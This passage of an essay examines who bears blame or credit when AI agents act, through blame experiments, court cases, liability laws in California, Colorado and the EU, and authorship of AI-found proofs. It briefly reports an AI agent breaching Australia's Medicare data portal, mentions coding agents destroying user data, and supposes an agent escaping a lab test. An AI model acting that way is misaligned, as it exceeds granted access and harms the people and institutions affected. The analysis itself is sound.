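|---|---|---|---|---|
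| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

If the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee in some areas of law, only A assigned blame correctly. B moved 8 of the AI's 15 points to the victim and the user, and C moved all 15 to them, plus 10 of the deployer's own. By this standard, some of the blame that belonged to the deployer went to others in 71 of 97 judgments (73%).

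Suppose instead that the AI's fault should simply drop out and the others should keep their proportions. The victim's 10% then becomes 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%, and B's answer is exactly right. Only C shifted blame towards the victim and the user. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for the other two, which had given the AI all of the fault.)

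Which figure to use therefore depends on who ought to answer for an AI system, and the experiment can't settle that. Someone who thinks of the agent as the deployer's employee or product will prefer the higher one. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively blamed the victim or the user more, because it leaves out those who only rescaled their earlier answer. Even the lower figure may be a little too high, because the study had no group that answered twice without new information, and some participants may just have changed their minds about the case. Both percentages leave out judgments that never blamed the AI. When those are included, blame leaked in about 18% of judgments by the first standard and 7% by the second.

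A small shift can still cost the victim a lot of money. In many American states, a victim's compensation falls in proportion to her share of the fault. If she lost $100,000, she could claim $90,000 after A's verdict but only $75,000 after C's. A few states give a victim nothing if she was even slightly at fault, so a juror there who raised her share from zero to 1% would cost her the whole amount. By the first standard, the victim's share rose in 40 of the 97 judgments, and by the second, in 13 of the 95. Elish's moral crumple zone describes operators who absorb blame for a system they barely control, whereas here some of the blame fell on the victim.

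Shifting blame to the user can also hurt the victim, because a private user often has less money than a company. The researchers suggest letting the victim claim everything she is owed from any careless defendant, which would help when the user can't pay. It would not help in the 23 judgments where the AI's blame went only to the victim.

In the last round, participants saw how their percentages would affect what each party paid. Few changed them to help the victim. Among those who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to win her compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. But most participants seem to have given their honest opinion about fault, regardless of how it affected the payments.

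The study also asked how far participants thought that AI systems in general can plan or feel, and their answers were at most weakly linked to how much they blamed the AI. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, had found a clearer link by asking about the particular AI in each story. In the first of Joo's studies, 180 people read about real types of incident, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and gave the company less. This is some support for Wasserziehr's warning that humanising AI helps its creators to dodge responsibility, although it is only a correlation. In two further experiments, Joo changed how human the AI seemed,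 for example by giving it a name, a hobby and a dog, and found that seeing a mind in it does increase the blame it gets. All of these data date from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### Responsibility and punishment

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examines what people do when they have to spend their own money to punish someone, rather than just rate a stranger in a story.

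Researchers had people choose between a selfish option, which paid them 100 points and a charity nothing, and a generous one, which paid them 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, some read advice recommending one of the options, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the person who had made the choice. A hundred points were worth £4. The researchers picked a tenth of the judges at random and carried out one decision by each.

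Judges spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.3 when the advice had recommended selfishness, and 6.1 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether a human or the AI had written the advice made practically no difference. After selfish advice, the averages were 4.35 for the human adviser and 4.33 for the AI, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point.

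The judges rated selfish people as more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them more. The rating scale may explain the difference, because the judges divided responsibility between the person and the adviser, as in the lending studies. If they thought an AI adviser could bear less responsibility than a human one, they had to assign more to the person. But they punished people for what they had done, which was the same selfish choice in both cases.

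If this is right, it also limits what we can conclude from the lending studies, because an employee who gets a larger share of the responsibility when her partner is a machine might not face a harsher penalty. Leib and colleagues planned the punishment measure in advance but treated the responsibility ratings as exploratory, so the contrast between the two is less certain than the punishment result. Their study was also about advice, and the people in it made the selfish choice themselves, whereas someone who delegates to an agent may not know what it will do.

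### Credit for a blog post

Far fewer studies examine credit than blame. The most useful, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), tested the claim that AI makes credit harder to earn but does not change blame. Several of the researchers had made that claim the year before.

The 1,802 participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had produced the post in one of three ways: with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing, or by hand with information from the internet. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

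For the useful post, credit depended on the method:

| Country | Loss of credit with a standard model, compared with no AI | Credit regained with a personalised model | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 19 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| United States | 25 points | 18 points | 7 points |
| China | 12 points | 5 points, not significant | 7 points |
| Singapore | no usable data | 18 points | no usable data |

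In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with using no AI. The remaining losses of credit were too small to be statistically significant, and Earp and colleagues conclude that Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as without AI. That slightly overstates the result, because some loss remained in all three countries and a larger study might well confirm it. But the personalised model clearly made up most of the loss in Britain and America.

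Many participants seem to have traced the credit back to Robin's earlier writing. A woman in Singapore said the model drew on "Robin's own work". Philosophers who trace credit in this way might be stricter. The pharmacist who spent a month teaching an agent to catch dangerous drug combinations was working towards that result, whereas Robin's old posts were about other things. Robin is more like the programmers whose code helped to train a coding agent, except that all the writing came from one person, which participants apparently thought was enough for Robin to deserve credit.

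Using a standard model did not reduce blame for the harmful post in any country with usable data. Blame was 11 points higher in the United Kingdom and did not differ significantly in the United States or China. Using a personalised model led to about as much blame as using a standard one. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' experience with AI and attitudes to technology. One American participant wrote that publishing something under your name makes it your responsibility.

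Earp and colleagues also found that Robin always got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. They warn against relying on this, because credit and blame had separate scales, and 60 points of credit may not mean the same as 60 points of blame. The difference also appeared when Robin had used no AI, so it may have nothing to do with technology. The better evidence for the asymmetry is that using a standard model lowered credit but did not lower blame, with each compared on its own scale.

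This fits the prediction well, but only for a careless user. Robin skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment can't show how people would judge someone who checked it carefully but missed a subtle error. Robin also wrote with a chatbot, while a user whose agent researched, wrote and published a post overnight would have done even less and might lose more of the credit.

The data are from July to September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. By June 2026, almost half of American adults had used such chatbots, according to the survey cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. People who use them every day might now think that good prompting takes more or less skill than they once supposed. Earp and colleagues also excluded nearly 30% of the British and American participants, mostly because they had misunderstood the story. The effect sizes are best treated as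 first estimates.

### Credit for an avoided crash

An AI system can also get credit itself. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver's car has an AI assistant that warns of danger by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was on for some participants and off for others, and the cars either crashed or just missed each other. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100.

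People rated the assistant, when it was switched on, 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash. They rated it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but much less responsible than the driver for a crash. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated didn't affect the ratings. Most participants described the assistant as a tool, even though they praised it for avoiding crashes.

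Longin and colleagues call the difference an outcome bias, but it could be reasonable. An assistant helps prevent a crash when its warning works, but it doesn't cause the crash when its warning fails. People might judge a lifeguard who shouts to a swimmer the same way. It would be fairer to compare an assistant whose warning works with one that causes a crash by giving false advice.

The ratings of the driver, unlike those of Robin, are all on one scale, so credit and blame can be compared directly. With the assistant on, people rated the driver 43 points less responsible for avoiding a crash and 28 points less responsible for having one. The driver therefore lost more credit than blame, roughly as the asymmetry predicts, but did not keep all of the blame. Perhaps AI reduces people's blame for a user who did her best in a difficult situation, as this driver may have done, but not for one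 who was careless, like Robin. No experiment described here has tested this.

A follow-up with 194 people used only the version with a crash, and the car had a similar warning system without AI. The researchers found no significant sharing of responsibility and concluded that AI's involvement makes the difference. The evidence for this is thin, because the follow-up was much smaller than the main study and the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the system was on. The follow-up also can't show whether people would praise an ordinary warning system for a near miss. Longin and colleagues want other researchers to repeat the main study in areas such as medicine and in other cultures.

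### How the philosophical views fare

Matthias and his critics disagree most about harms that happen even though everyone took proper care, and none of these stories clearly describes such a harm. The closest is the first version of the bank robbery, in which Henry makes an innocent request and no developer is mentioned. Participants gave Henry 45 points of blame on average. Some of them evidently thought a user can be to blame even when the agent chooses the means, but individual ratings varied too much to show a common intuition.

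Danaher predicted that after a machine did harm, people would look for someone to punish and might choose a scapegoat. People blamed Henry when he had only talked about his plans, and jurors raised the victim's share, which both fit this prediction. However, Danaher thought people would look for a human because a robot is not a suitable target, whereas many volunteers readily blamed the AI. Scapegoating may be a greater danger when a court or an employer insists on naming a person.

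When the people behind an AI system had been careless or malicious, the volunteers' judgments matched the view that those people are to blame. Nyholm's example of an adult who directs a child to rob a bank is almost the same as Henry's order to the AI, and the volunteers judged Henry's order as Nyholm would. They also blamed the developer heavily. Königs treats knowingly running a risk as worse than failing to look for it, but the volunteers did not. They gave 78 points of blame to the developer who ignored a worrying test and 82 to the one who skipped proper tests, a difference that was not significant. They may have blamed the first developer less than they otherwise would have because that case also involved a criminal user, who was easier to blame.

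How much people blame the AI itself depends on how they are asked. When people rated the AI on its own scale, they gave it more than 70 points of blame for choosing to rob a bank. When they had to divide a fixed total of blame among several parties, the AI got 8% in Joo's study, and most of the mock jurors gave it none. Many people may be willing to blame an AI as long as this doesn't reduce the blame on anyone else. That would fit Altehenger and Menges's view that we can have reasons to blame a system without excusing its makers. But people also talk this way about bad weather or an unreliable car, and we can't tell from the ratings whether participants meant anything more.

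Kiener's view is the hardest to judge, because none of these studies asked who ought to explain or apologise. The lending studies come closest. Volunteers accepted about half of the responsibility for a mistake they had no reason to think they had made, and a little more if their partner was an AI. The slider offered only the words "I am responsible", so they may have meant that they were to blame, that they were in charge, or that the applicants could rightly expect an answer from them. Researchers could separate these meanings by asking, in a case like the dentist's, whether she is to blame for the cancelled appointment and, separately, whether she owes her patient an explanation.

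## Who bears the blame in practice, from software to medicine

Real courts face the same restriction as the mock jurors who wanted to blame the AI. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* adds that it cannot compensate anyone either. Somebody else may have to pay, but that doesn't prove that anyone was to blame.

### How the law chooses who pays

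Negligence is the legal ground closest to blame. Other rules can make people pay without any fault of their own.

Under **vicarious liability**, an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee wrongfully causes in the course of her job, even if the employer chose and supervised her well. The doctrine normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one. A court that wants to treat the agent like an employee must therefore extend the doctrine or find that the employer itself was careless.

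**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In its strict form, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A kettle that explodes is defective no matter how well the factory was run. It is harder to decide when an AI agent is defective, since even a good one makes some mistakes.

**Contract terms** divide losses between the parties to the contract. A customer can agree to bear a loss that was the seller's fault, but she can't make that agreement for a stranger.

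Courts also need a rule for cases with several defendants. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, while one defendant is 1% at fault and another 98%. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the first owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from the first, which must then try to recover $98,000 from the second. The first defendant may end up paying 99 times its share, even though it is no more to blame than before.

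### Customer service and court filings

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

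In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

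Rivers found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so he did not need to rely on vicarious liability. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so we can't tell from the decision which precaution the airline left out. A careful company whose chatbot made one rare mistake might also have lost.

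Fault is much clearer in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research and got court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing them without checking them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, both men at first stood by the citations. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

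Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for failing in their own duties and for standing by the cases ChatGPT had invented after they had reason to doubt them. American federal courts require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a document. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so the lawyers could have checked each one without having to predict when ChatGPT would invent one.

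### Software agents

When a coding agent destroys its user's data, the contract often determines who bears the loss. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that a user who accepts a tool's terms becomes responsible for using it safely, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. The paper acknowledges that people often accept such terms with little thought and long before anything goes wrong. In finance, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan likewise leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer.

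Other terms limit how much a provider has to pay. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under a cap like that, a customer who pays $20 a month and loses data worth $200,000 could recover at most $240.

These terms apply to careful and careless customers alike. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce them in the worst cases, such as fraud, but otherwise a user who took every precaution, and so is not to blame for the mistake, can still be left with nearly the whole loss.

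A vendor's terms do not bind third parties such as the rental firms that relied on PocketOS. The firms would still have found it hard to win a negligence claim against Cursor or Railway, because British and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no contract with the defendant.

### Driving

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

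The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's third of that was about $43 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. Florida reserves punitive damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, roughly the level of fault that Danaher requires for retribution. The jury therefore condemned Tesla as well as ordering it to compensate the victims, though it put most of the responsibility on the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road.

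Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before any crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its vehicle approved as self-driving must agree to answer to regulators for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, then can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, such as when it speeds. She is still responsible for things like insurance and must take over when the vehicle gives her proper warning. This deals with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to expecting drivers to stay alert for rare accidents.

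An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The victim of an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle claims from its insurer without having to prove that anyone was careless, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was responsible. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Medicine

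The main English rule on medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), where the court held that a doctor is not negligent if she acts in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Later courts added that this opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny.

Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she will probably be liable unless other responsible doctors would have given that dose. If she gives the usual dose instead, she probably won't be liable, even if the higher one would have saved the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen observed in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that American law similarly encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients lose the benefit of the program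 when its advice is better than the doctor's judgment.

Accepted practice can change. Once most radiologists rely on a program to find tumours, a radiologist who ignores its warning without a good reason may be negligent.

Legal fault and blameworthiness can also differ here. A doctor who is convinced that the program is right, but gives the usual dose to protect herself, has a good legal defence and still deserves some blame. Conversely, a doctor who follows a program for excellent reasons before the rest of her profession trusts it may be legally at fault without deserving blame. If an English hospital employs the doctor, it normally pays for her negligence through vicarious liability, which applies because a human employee has committed the wrong.

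### Hiring

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability, although it was not the employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because its software allegedly did part of their job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

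If the software did put a protected group at a disadvantage, Mobley may not have to show that anyone intended it. American law prohibits some practices that do this without sufficient justification, whatever the motive. The employers and Workday could both be liable even if the employers never knew how the software ranked people and Workday didn't know whom each employer was rejecting. They would also be to blame if they had good reason to test the results for bias and did not.

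### Public services

Australia's "robodebt" scheme used simple automation, not an AI agent, but it shows that when a government delegates, the people who pay for the mistakes may not be the people to blame. The system spread people's annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment from welfare claimants whose fortnightly reports did not match the average. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government paid A$112 million in compensation, in addition to refunds. The money came from taxpayers, but the people to blame were the ministers and officials whom a royal commission criticised in 2023.

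In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government had delegated nothing to the agent and was one of the victims. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

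Whether OpenAI was to blame for the breach depends on what it could have foreseen and how well it had contained the agent. But if people at the company knew about the breach well before September, they chose to keep it from the government, and the agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse that choice.

| Domain | Who delegated | Who paid or was penalised | Was that party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
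| Software agents | The user | Often the user, under the vendor's terms | Not necessarily |
| Customer service (*Moffatt*) | The airline | The airline | Yes, it was careless |
| Driving (Florida verdict) | The driver | Tesla, by verdict; the driver settled | Yes, both, according to the jury |
| Driving (British statutes) | The user-in-charge | The insurer first | No |
| Medicine (*Bolam*) | The doctor | The doctor's employer or insurer | The doctor must be; the payer need not be |
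| Hiring (*Mobley*) | The employers | Not settled by the 2024 and 2025 rulings | Not settled by those rulings |
| Court filings (*Mata*) | One of the lawyers | Both lawyers and their firm | Yes, they acted in bad faith |
| Public services (robodebt) | The government | Taxpayers | No, but ministers and officials were |
| Public services (Medicare breach) | OpenAI | Unresolved in November 2026 | Not established |

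The defendants who lost in court were mostly at fault, but this is weak evidence that blame gaps are rare, because victims tend to sue, and to win, when they can point to someone's carelessness. The dentist whose agent cancelled an urgent appointment had been careful, so her patient would probably lose a negligence case or never bring one.

### California's ban on one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from pleading that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The rule, set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The barred defence sounds much like Matthias's argument, and the law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had tried it. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents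 the measure as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

The ban still allows a defendant to argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. In a Californian court, the dentist could not defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but she could show that she had taken care, and she would probably win.

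So the statute stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as an excuse in itself, but it still lets them use Matthias's point about foresight. That seems right if the law is meant to hold people liable only when they are to blame, but it doesn't help a patient who needs money for her hospital bill.

### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, using an automated tool is no defence, and the court must divide liability between the company that built the tool and the company that used it according to how much each was at fault.

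Suppose a screening tool unlawfully turns away a loan applicant who loses $100,000 as a result, and the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the lender 30%. Each owes damages in proportion to its fault, so the developer owes $70,000 and the lender $30,000. If the lender has gone bankrupt, the applicant bears the remaining $30,000 loss herself, unless other state law lets her collect it from the developer.

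The developer is not liable under this rule if the lender used the tool in a way that the developer had not intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. The developer's documentation therefore plays a role like that of Matthias's operating manual. A developer could try to reduce its liability by documenting very few uses, but that won't work if it advertises more. The statute also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. A large vendor therefore can't shift this liability to its customers by contract, as it often can when an agent deletes their data.

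Colorado also creates duties that do not depend on fault. A deployer must explain a harmful decision in plain language within thirty days, including the part the tool played. On request, it must also offer a review, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and does not simply defer to the system. The junior employee who approves two hundred agent actions an hour would hardly count. The duty to explain resembles the answerability that Kiener thinks people owe even when they are blameless.

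Duties like these can narrow a blame gap as well as determine who pays. A company that never thought of offering a review may have some excuse if no rule requires one. Once a rule does, a company that leaves the review out has knowingly or carelessly ignored a requirement, and we can blame it for that even if nobody could have predicted the tool's mistake.

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces an earlier Colorado AI act that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A federal court had paused enforcement of that act in April after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The new version drops the old one's governance requirements and relies more on allocating liability (Future of Privacy Forum, *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*).

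Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to explain and review, and a company usually gets sixty days to correct a violation first. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and objects that this gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Consumers might object that this policy ignores ordinary carelessness.

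### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) separates compensation from blame. It counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI agent can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

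The directive also helps victims who cannot show what went wrong inside a complicated system. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the victim shows that one is likely, the court must presume it exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to escape liability to the victim. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them.

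A manufacturer still avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software it continues to control, that knowledge includes what was learned after release. A developer that releases software in January and still controls it in June can't use this defence if reports in June would have revealed the defect.

Strict liability thus makes a developer pay for harm from defects it could have discovered, even if it missed them without being careless and so is not to blame. But the defence protects manufacturers from liability for errors of a kind that nobody could have discovered. The victims of those errors may have no one to blame and receive no money from the manufacturer.

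Many other losses fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its customer database. The directive also does not compensate someone whose agent merely wastes her money.

The EU product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but countries must first write it into national law. By September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition*. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's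 government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky builds his own software with a coding agent and was about to let other people test his first app. If he sells an app that harms someone, he will count as its manufacturer, even if an agent wrote most of the code.

If an agent causes harm before its developer has released it, for example by escaping from a laboratory test, the victim might have no claim, because a manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. In October 2026 the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that would cover testing and development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Commission had proposed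 a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, on the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But complying with safety rules is different from compensating people when something still goes wrong, and a victim may need both.

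### One error under several sets of rules

A single mistake by an agent can fall under several of these rules at once. Suppose a home-care company in Germany uses a newly released agent to manage its staff records. Two carers have the same name, and the agent merges their files. One of them, Anna, now appears to have let her medical training lapse, so the agent takes her off the rota. A diabetic patient misses his insulin and ends up in hospital, Anna loses a month's pay, and the company loses a profitable contract.

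The patient is in the strongest position. If a court finds the agent defective, he can claim compensation for his injury from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, and he may also be able to sue the care company for negligence. The directive does not cover Anna's lost pay. She would have to use employment law or European data protection law, and under the latter the company can avoid paying if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event. How much of its own loss the company can recover depends on its contract with the vendor, which may limit the claim to a year's fees.

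Moral blame doesn't divide up this way. Perhaps the company should have had someone confirm any change that would stop a carer from working. If so, it made one careless decision and is to blame for it whichever victim complains. The law may still give the patient full compensation, Anna some of what she lost, and the company almost nothing.

Suppose the agent also sends Anna's record to a hospital where she works at weekends, and the hospital's own agent suspends her. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* would apply its Downstream Principle, which makes whoever receives something responsible for deciding to accept it. This gives the hospital a good reason to check the record before suspending anyone. The principle is less helpful when an organisation receives thousands of records a day, and it should not excuse the care company, which could expect the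 hospital to trust the record.

The patient doesn't have to sort any of this out, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce what it owes him because someone else also made a mistake. Anna has no such protection for her lost wages. She may have to bring separate claims against the care company and the hospital, and each can argue that the other should have noticed that there were two carers with her name.

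## Who gets the credit in mathematics, publishing and invention

No court decides who deserves praise for a success the way courts decide who has to pay for a harm. In research, the closest thing to an official decision about credit is a paper's list of authors. Mathematicians care a great deal about this list because credit is most of what they get for discovering a theorem, which nobody can patent or charge others for using.

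In 2026 AI systems solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and the people who ran the systems made different choices about whose names to put on the papers. In May OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. In August Anthropic (2026) described a new result about the Riemann zeta function as "Claude's paper", which two of the company's mathematicians had studied and validated. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help, according to *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (ABC News, 2026).

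### Taking responsibility and giving up the credit

OpenAI released ten more results in August, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computing. OpenAI's staff then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

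OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the mathematical arguments to its system. The company argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work.

This contradicted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. Under the declaration, a paper's human authors remain solely responsible for its correctness and citations, however much they used AI. Credit should also go only to humans, because AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

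Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who helped write the declaration, replied to OpenAI in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He regards human authorship as a political position that can't be deduced from an abstract concept of the author. He also quotes a private message from one of the declaration's authors, who thought it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take "all responsibility and no credit".

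OpenAI was clever to give up credit for its staff, because a company that sells a model gains more advertising from a theorem proved by the model than from one proved by its employees. But a self-interested statement can still be true. If the staff did not find the arguments, they do not deserve credit for them, even if the company gains by saying so.

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck gave Fortnow another reason for leaving names off the paper in May. He said the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to prompt the model and check the proof. Fortnow agreed, and compared the paper to one on the Higgs boson whose author line reads only "ATLAS Collaboration". But that paper lists nearly three thousand physicists at the end, and Fortnow thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes in a journal.

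The declaration claims both that AI systems should get no credit and that credit for every result belongs to some human. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, because it is possible that nobody deserves credit for the central idea of a proof, which would be a praise gap. Harris's political reasons might still justify putting a human name on the paper, for example to make sure that someone checks it, but they would not show that the person named deserved the praise.

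### Why an author has to answer for the work

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic journals. Its rule, which Fortnow quotes, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also excludes chatbots and requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in a policy that Harris quotes, requires each author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper.

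All three bodies link credit to blame. Readers who find an error need someone to correct it, and a person whose name is on a paper has a strong reason to check it first.

In 2013, the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that they had solved the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Within days, a gap emerged in their argument that they could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised not to announce anything more until other specialists had reviewed it. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) calls their honesty exemplary. They earned some credit for taking responsibility for the mistake, though none for solving the problem.

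When a model finds a proof by itself, nobody meets the ACM's conditions for authorship unless preparing the manuscript is enough of a contribution. The model made the intellectual contribution but cannot take responsibility for it, and the staff who can may have contributed too little. Harris points out that OpenAI will have to name human authors to publish in an ACM journal. If the company lists its staff anyway, it risks breaking the ACM's ban on gift authorship, which means naming people as authors who have not earned it.

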